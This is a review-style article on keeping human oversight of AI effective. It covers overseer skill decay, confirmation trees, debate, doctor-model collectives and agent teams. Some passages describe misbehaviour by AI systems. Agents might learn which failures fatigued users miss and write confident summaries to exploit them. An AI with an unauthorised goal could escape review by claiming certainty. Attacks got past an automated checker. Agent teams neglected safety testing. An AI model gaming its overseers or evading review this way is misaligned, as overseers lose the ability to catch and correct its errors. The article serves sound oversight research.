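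Both scores come from tests taken straight after using the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the drop as a decline from before the study started. Participants' accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, did not change significantly. If they had lost the skill itself, that score should have fallen too. They may instead have put less effort into the final test once they were used to having help. They may also have become bored, which can't be ruled out because everyone used the chatbot, leaving no comparison group.

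The 21-point gain is probably overstated as well, because the researchers first removed the six items that the AI misjudged. The decline was mainly on fake items, which is worrying for oversight because overseers need to notice what is false. About a quarter of participants felt they were improving.

People also did better alone after conversations in which the chatbot asked questions and guided their reasoning, and worse after it gave them the answer, according to MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*. This is only an association, as the chatbot may have given more direct answers to people who were already struggling.

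### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues sum up their objection to current agent designs as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users who tire of approving an agent's steps start to rely on quick signs of quality, such as a fluent explanation. If developers treat those approvals as evidence of success, training will favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, and the next user will check even less. An agent might also learn which failures users rarely notice.

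Anthropic's experiment supports the first step of this argument. The effect on training is a prediction that Mitchell and colleagues do not test.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as a plan unfolds. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up.

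A better objection is that some people learn from AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on their own than those who had trained without it, although the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. Clinical officers at Penda made fewer of the mistakes that triggered red alerts as they gained experience with the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

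These results give good reason to doubt that using AI always erodes skill. But the doctors still steered the camera and inspected the bowel themselves, and Penda's officers still examined their patients. Someone who only approves an agent's commands gets much less practice at writing code, so the medical studies may understate how much skill people lose by overseeing agents. A direct test would follow people who oversee agents for months and measure how well they could still do the work alone.

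### Updates to an autonomous agent

An autonomous agent can change suddenly when its developer updates it, although it does not get tired. Anthropic revised its automated checker after the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past it. On a separate set of attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

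A developer can test each version of an AI agent on the same cases and bring back the old one if the new one is worse, which nobody can do with a doctor whose skills have declined. But a bad update affects every copy of an agent at once, while people decline at different rates, so some may still catch what others miss. Hybrids face both declining human skills and bad updates. A pharmacist who has learned where one model tends to go wrong may also look for errors in the wrong places after an update.

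### Why a one-day trial can mislead

Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right. On the first day, a person corrects 4 of its 10 mistakes and changes 2 of its correct answers to wrong ones. The table shows two ways this could change over the following months. In both, useful corrections fall by 70%, the same proportion as in Anthropic's experiment.

| | Mistakes corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Hybrid's accuracy |
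|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 4 | 2 | 92% |
| After habituation, with 70% fewer rejections of any kind | 1.2 | 0.6 | 90.6% |
| After skill loss, with as many correct answers spoiled | 1.2 | 2 | 89.2% |

A one-day trial would show 92% accuracy in either case. Habituation would later remove most of the hybrid's useful corrections but lower its accuracy by only 1.4 points, so an organisation that tracked accuracy alone might not notice. Skill loss would eventually make the hybrid perform worse than the AI alone.

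A trial can also exaggerate the benefit of AI if the people working without it have already come to rely on it. Before the Polish clinics introduced AI, their doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the same doctors found them in 22.4% of patients examined without AI and 25.3% of those examined with it. Comparing only the two later figures shows a gain of about three percentage points from AI, although both are below the original rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this problem may have inflated the benefits reported in randomised trials of AI for colonoscopy.

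Short trials can underestimate a hybrid's performance when people get feedback, because they may learn when to distrust the AI, as participants did in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. An overseer watching for rare failures gets little such feedback, so good performance on the first day is more likely to fade.

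## Which arrangements preserve people's corrections?

A person's correction is most likely to survive if they judge the case without seeing the AI's answer, and a rule fixed in advance then counts their judgement. Answering first is not enough, because physicians in the heart-sound study who answered first could still give up a correct answer once they saw the AI's advice. Keeping the judgements apart takes extra work, and an AI that is much better than the people can still outperform the combination.

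### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, describe a simple rule of this kind for yes-or-no decisions. In the clinic, it would work as follows:

1. A pharmacist and the AI each decide whether to approve a prescription, without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second pharmacist decides.

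Let each person be right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and suppose that their errors are independent. The tree reaches the right answer in three ways:

- The first person and the AI are both right: ha.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right: h²(1 − a).
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right: ha(1 − h).

These add up to h² + 2ha(1 − h). With h = 0.75 and a = 0.80, the tree is right about 86% of the time (0.5625 + 0.30), compared with 84% for a majority vote of three people. The tree uses an average of 1.35 people per case, compared with about 2.4 for a vote that stops once two people agree.

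The tree works because it overturns the AI's answer only if two people independently contradict it. In this example, useful corrections make up 11.25% of all cases and false overrides 5%. If one person decided everything and ignored the AI, the figures would be 15% and 20%. Requiring a second person therefore loses a quarter of the useful corrections but prevents three-quarters of the false overrides. With people who are right 75% of the time, the tree is more accurate than the AI alone as long as the AI's accuracy is below 90%.

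The tree also limits the damage from a corrupted AI. If someone made the AI wrong every time, the tree would still be right in h², or 56%, of cases. One person working alone would be right in 75% of cases, and an autonomous agent corrupted in the same way would never be right.

Shared errors reduce the gain. Berger and colleagues measure them with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Their formulas give these results for the same h and a:

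| κ between people | κ between person and AI | Three-person vote | Tree | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84.4% | 86.3% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 77.3% | 79.8% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80% |

When κ is 0.5 between people and 0.2 between a person and the AI, useful corrections fall slightly, to about 10% of cases. But false overrides double to about 10%, because two people who think alike often make the same mistake and outvote the AI when it is right.

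Berger and colleagues found similar results when they applied the tree to six existing datasets in which people and an AI had judged the same cases. The tree beat a three-person vote on all six and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. Its lead was about 10 percentage points on one set of skin-cancer images and on questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, but only 2.3 points on predictions of whether defendants would be rearrested. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree on every dataset, so the tree is a good choice mainly where a person must approve the decision or where nobody fully trusts the AI.

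Nobody in these datasets used the tree. In a live version, the second pharmacist would know that a disagreement had prompted the call. A pharmacist who had learned that the AI was usually right might try to guess which answer was the AI's and side with it.

A clinic can also choose which kind of correction to protect. An AI usually gives a probability, and the clinic decides how high it must be to count as a yes. If the clinic sets that threshold so low that the AI flags every skin lesion as cancer, one doctor's suspicion is enough to send a patient for tests, and two doctors must both consider the lesion harmless to rule tests out.

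### Collectives of doctors and language models

There are thousands of possible diagnoses, so doctors and an AI may disagree and both be far from right. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined 40,762 diagnoses that doctors made of 2,133 written cases with the lists of diagnoses that five language models gave for the same cases. The doctors had not seen the models' lists. A program translated every diagnosis into standard medical terms, so different names for one disease counted as the same answer.

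Each diagnosis then received a score of w/r from each physician or model that listed it, where r is its place on the list and w is a weight based on past accuracy. Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists disease A and then B, while a model with a weight of 1.2 lists C and then A. A scores 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, C scores 1.2 and B scores 0.5. The physician's first choice wins despite the model's greater weight, because the model also listed it.

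A physician and a model together did better than either alone, although most of the models outperformed the average physician. Adding physicians also improved the combined answer of all five models. According to the published error rates, the model with the fewest misses left the right diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases, and a physician named it in about 30% of those. Combining that model's list perfectly with one physician's would therefore have raised the share of cases with the right diagnosis listed from 66% to about 76%.

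The gain came from physicians and models making different mistakes. The models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong. Wrong answers from physicians and models therefore tended to be spread across many diseases, while right answers named the same one.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and a stronger model would leave physicians fewer errors to correct. The website that supplied the cases chose them partly for their educational value, so Zöller and colleagues consider the gains they measured an upper limit on what a clinic could expect.

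A formula stops a doctor from discarding a good answer, whether the AI's or their own, but many clinics will want a doctor to decide. *From Tool to Teammate* describes the two collaborative procedures that improved doctors' diagnoses in the trial by Everett and colleagues. The clinician and the AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then wrote a comparison of where they agreed and disagreed. The order in which they gave their opinions made no significant difference. The trial did not test a biased AI, which could present the clinician's view unfairly in the comparison.

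### Debate

These methods need people who can form a useful view on their own. Debate is a proposal for questions too hard for the overseer. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI judges which is right. Each side is meant to expose the other's mistakes.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 decisions from people recruited online. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison condition called consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned answer, which might be wrong, and the participant could question the copy.

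| Arrangement | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 57.1% |

Only the improvements for a single judge and for the two kinds of vote were statistically significant. In the groups that talked among themselves, accuracy was already 63.0% before the discussion began, and talking did not raise it. In the mixed groups, one person deliberated with two models that had to defend opposite statements. The person's accuracy was three points higher after the discussion, a difference that could be due to chance.

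The single-judge result is weaker than it looks. People started below 50%, so a debate that merely confused them into guessing would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points. With roughly 90 people in this group, 57.6% is also too close to 50% to rule out guessing. The weighted vote gives better evidence because 65.3% is clearly above chance. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes from answers they had collected for the other debate conditions, so the result needs confirmation from a new experiment.

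Weighting votes by confidence gave more influence to people who were more likely to be right. Among people who had judged after reading a debate, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74% of those whose confidence was at least 75 out of 100.

The title overgeneralizes about AI judges. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, lowered that of Google's small model Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%, and made no significant difference to several others. Most of the larger models could already answer most of the questions, so they had less room to improve. In other tests, the researchers told models to hold a false belief but revise it if they saw good reasons, and the models may have had trouble following both instructions.

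Discussion led some AI judges to abandon correct minority views. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. A vote avoids this problem because each participant's judgement counts even if they can't persuade the others.

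### Teams made only of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of AI agents can be less safe than a single agent running on the same model, so adding agents may not be a good substitute for human checkers. One task was to write a program to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test would cost at least $1,445 per patient even with no unnecessary treatment.

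A lone agent usually gave more weight to safety than a team of one manager and eight programmers. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the lone agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and only one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a news recommendation task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

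The researchers attributed much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, discovered fewer harmful results and were less likely to fix those they found. Across all five models, lone agents led by an average of 24 points, but by only 4 after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent in a run had tested the program, discovered the problem and tried to fix it. This link is a statistical association, and it was much weaker on the news task.

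Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions mentioned safety. Naming one programming agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written statement of the system's safety goals, which made the other agents more cautious. A person could fill the same role in a hybrid system, but the experiment included only Claude models.

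In those teams, all the agents worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user and had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared these teams with a single agent that served everyone. With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, and the single agent achieved 64%. In the clinic, when information about urgent patients arrived over several calls, the teams handled 70% of cases successfully and the single agent 85%.

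In some failures, a correction arrived but had no effect. In one set of tasks, agents placed a group food order or travel booking that had to respect one user's special request. The agent that completed the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of cases, but had it in view when it ordered in only 47% to 67%. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed cases, compared with 46% for a simple rerun. Letting only a lead agent place the order did little better than a rerun, although team leads had helped with the computing budget.

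These results are consistent with the case for separate judgements. Two pharmacists can judge a prescription separately because a rule then combines their answers. But when several agents book appointments on the same calendar, each booking changes which times are left for the others, so someone also has to coordinate their actions.

### Dividing the work in advance

An organisation can also protect human judgement by deciding beforehand which work people will do. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) offers a way to choose. Let x be the AI's estimate of the chance that a statement is true, and V(x) the chance that a person judges the statement correctly after seeing x. If the AI's estimates are well calibrated, the AI alone is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The AI should decide the case if that probability is higher than V(x), and a person should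 decide it otherwise.

Suppose an AI's confidence matches its accuracy, and people are right 85% of the time when its confidence is 95% and 70% of the time when its confidence is 60%. The AI should decide the 95% cases, because people would lower accuracy by ten points, and people should decide the 60% cases, where they would raise it by ten.

Agarwal and colleagues measured V(x) in a fact-checking experiment and used it to predict the accuracy of five arrangements, each to within 1.6 percentage points. The best arrangement automated the cases where the AI, GPT-4o, was confident and gave people the rest along with its estimate. Withholding the estimate made almost no difference to accuracy, so people could have judged the uncertain cases independently. The earlier radiology experiment on which Moehring worked supported a similar division. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against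 human-AI collaboration* (2023), recommends giving cases either to people or to the AI, but rarely to a person with AI help.

Better models leave less for people to do. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best division of work between people and GPT-5.6 Sol would still send some statements to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation.

Like automatic routing, this division leaves the AI's confident mistakes unchecked. An AI with an unauthorised goal could avoid review by claiming to be sure. A clinic could reduce this risk by also having people review a random sample of the confident cases, or by splitting the tasks in each case between the AI and a person. For example, the AI could check for drug interactions while a pharmacist phoned the patient about symptoms and other medicines.

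### Designing the AI around the person

Most developers train an AI to be as accurate as possible by itself. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, Moehring suggested complementary training, which teaches the AI to focus on information that people are not already using. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* summarises Moehring's argument that a slightly weaker AI could then help the human-AI team perform better.

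In the cue model of Amin and colleagues, a developer who tests only the AI can choose the one that helps the person less. In the earlier example, an AI with a precision of 8 and half of its cues in common with the person gave the assisted person a loss of 0.124, while the AI alone had a loss of 0.111. With an AI that has a precision of only 5 but no cues in common, the assisted person's loss is 1/(1 + 4 + 5) = 0.100, which is lower than both. The weaker AI alone would have a loss of 0.167, so it would look worse in a test without the person.

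This calculation assumes that the AI is honest. A clinic that doubted this would still want some overlap so that people could check the AI's claims.

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, limit how often an AI may discard a correct human answer. A doctor lists the diagnoses they consider possible, and the AI returns a revised list. The simplest version sets two requirements:

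- If the right diagnosis is on the doctor's list, the AI drops it with probability at most ε.
- If the right diagnosis is missing from the doctor's list, the AI adds it with probability at least 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.05, for example, the AI could drop at most one in 20 of the correct diagnoses the doctor had listed. A version for longer conversations receives the true answer after each case and adjusts how readily the AI adds or removes items. It kept errors at the chosen levels in simulated medical consultations and in an experiment where crowdworkers solved picture puzzles. Changing the limits also changed people's accuracy in the expected direction. The limits apply only to the AI's list, so a doctor can still pick the wrong item from it. The method also needs the true answer soon after each decision, which many clinics never get.

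### Speed, volume and cost

Arrangements that wait for a person's answer do not suit a trading algorithm that places thousands of orders a minute. People can only set limits for it beforehand. Prediction markets are even slower than these arrangements. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) ran 12-hour markets in which people traded alongside programs on whether 30 scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. These mixed markets generally matched or beat markets with programs alone, but did worse in marketing and education.

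These methods are also hard to use for large numbers of decisions. At the accuracies in the first example, a clinic with 1,000 prescriptions a day would need 1,350 pharmacist judgements a day to run the confirmation tree. Debates in the experiment by Carro and colleagues contain up to 600 words, which take about two and a half minutes to read, so one judge would need up to about 42 hours to read 1,000 similar debates. A clinic could reserve these methods for dangerous or irreversible decisions and a random sample of the rest.

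| Arrangement | What it protects | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid confirmation tree | Corrections that two people make independently | One or two people per case | Beat three-person votes on six datasets, but not the AI alone; no live test |
| Weighted collective | Right answers that other members missed or ranked low | Several separate judgements, and past results to set the weights | Beat people alone and models alone on written medical cases, with older models |
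| Debate and a separate vote | Judgement on unfamiliar questions when one adviser may be wrong | Several people per case, each reading up to 600 words | One experiment, with votes calculated afterwards |
| Hybrid prediction market | Knowledge that trading programs lack | Hours per question, and money for traders | 30 studies, with mixed results by field |
| Named safety lead | Attention to problems that fall between tasks | One member with authority over the whole system | Helped AI teams; untested with a human lead |
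| Division by AI confidence | Human judgement on uncertain cases | Confident mistakes go unchecked | Worked in fact-checking; little gain with a 2026 model |
| Complementary training | New information for the person | A weaker AI whose claims are harder to check | Theory only |
| Limits on what the AI may drop | Correct answers the person already had | True answers soon after each case | Simulations and one crowdworker experiment |
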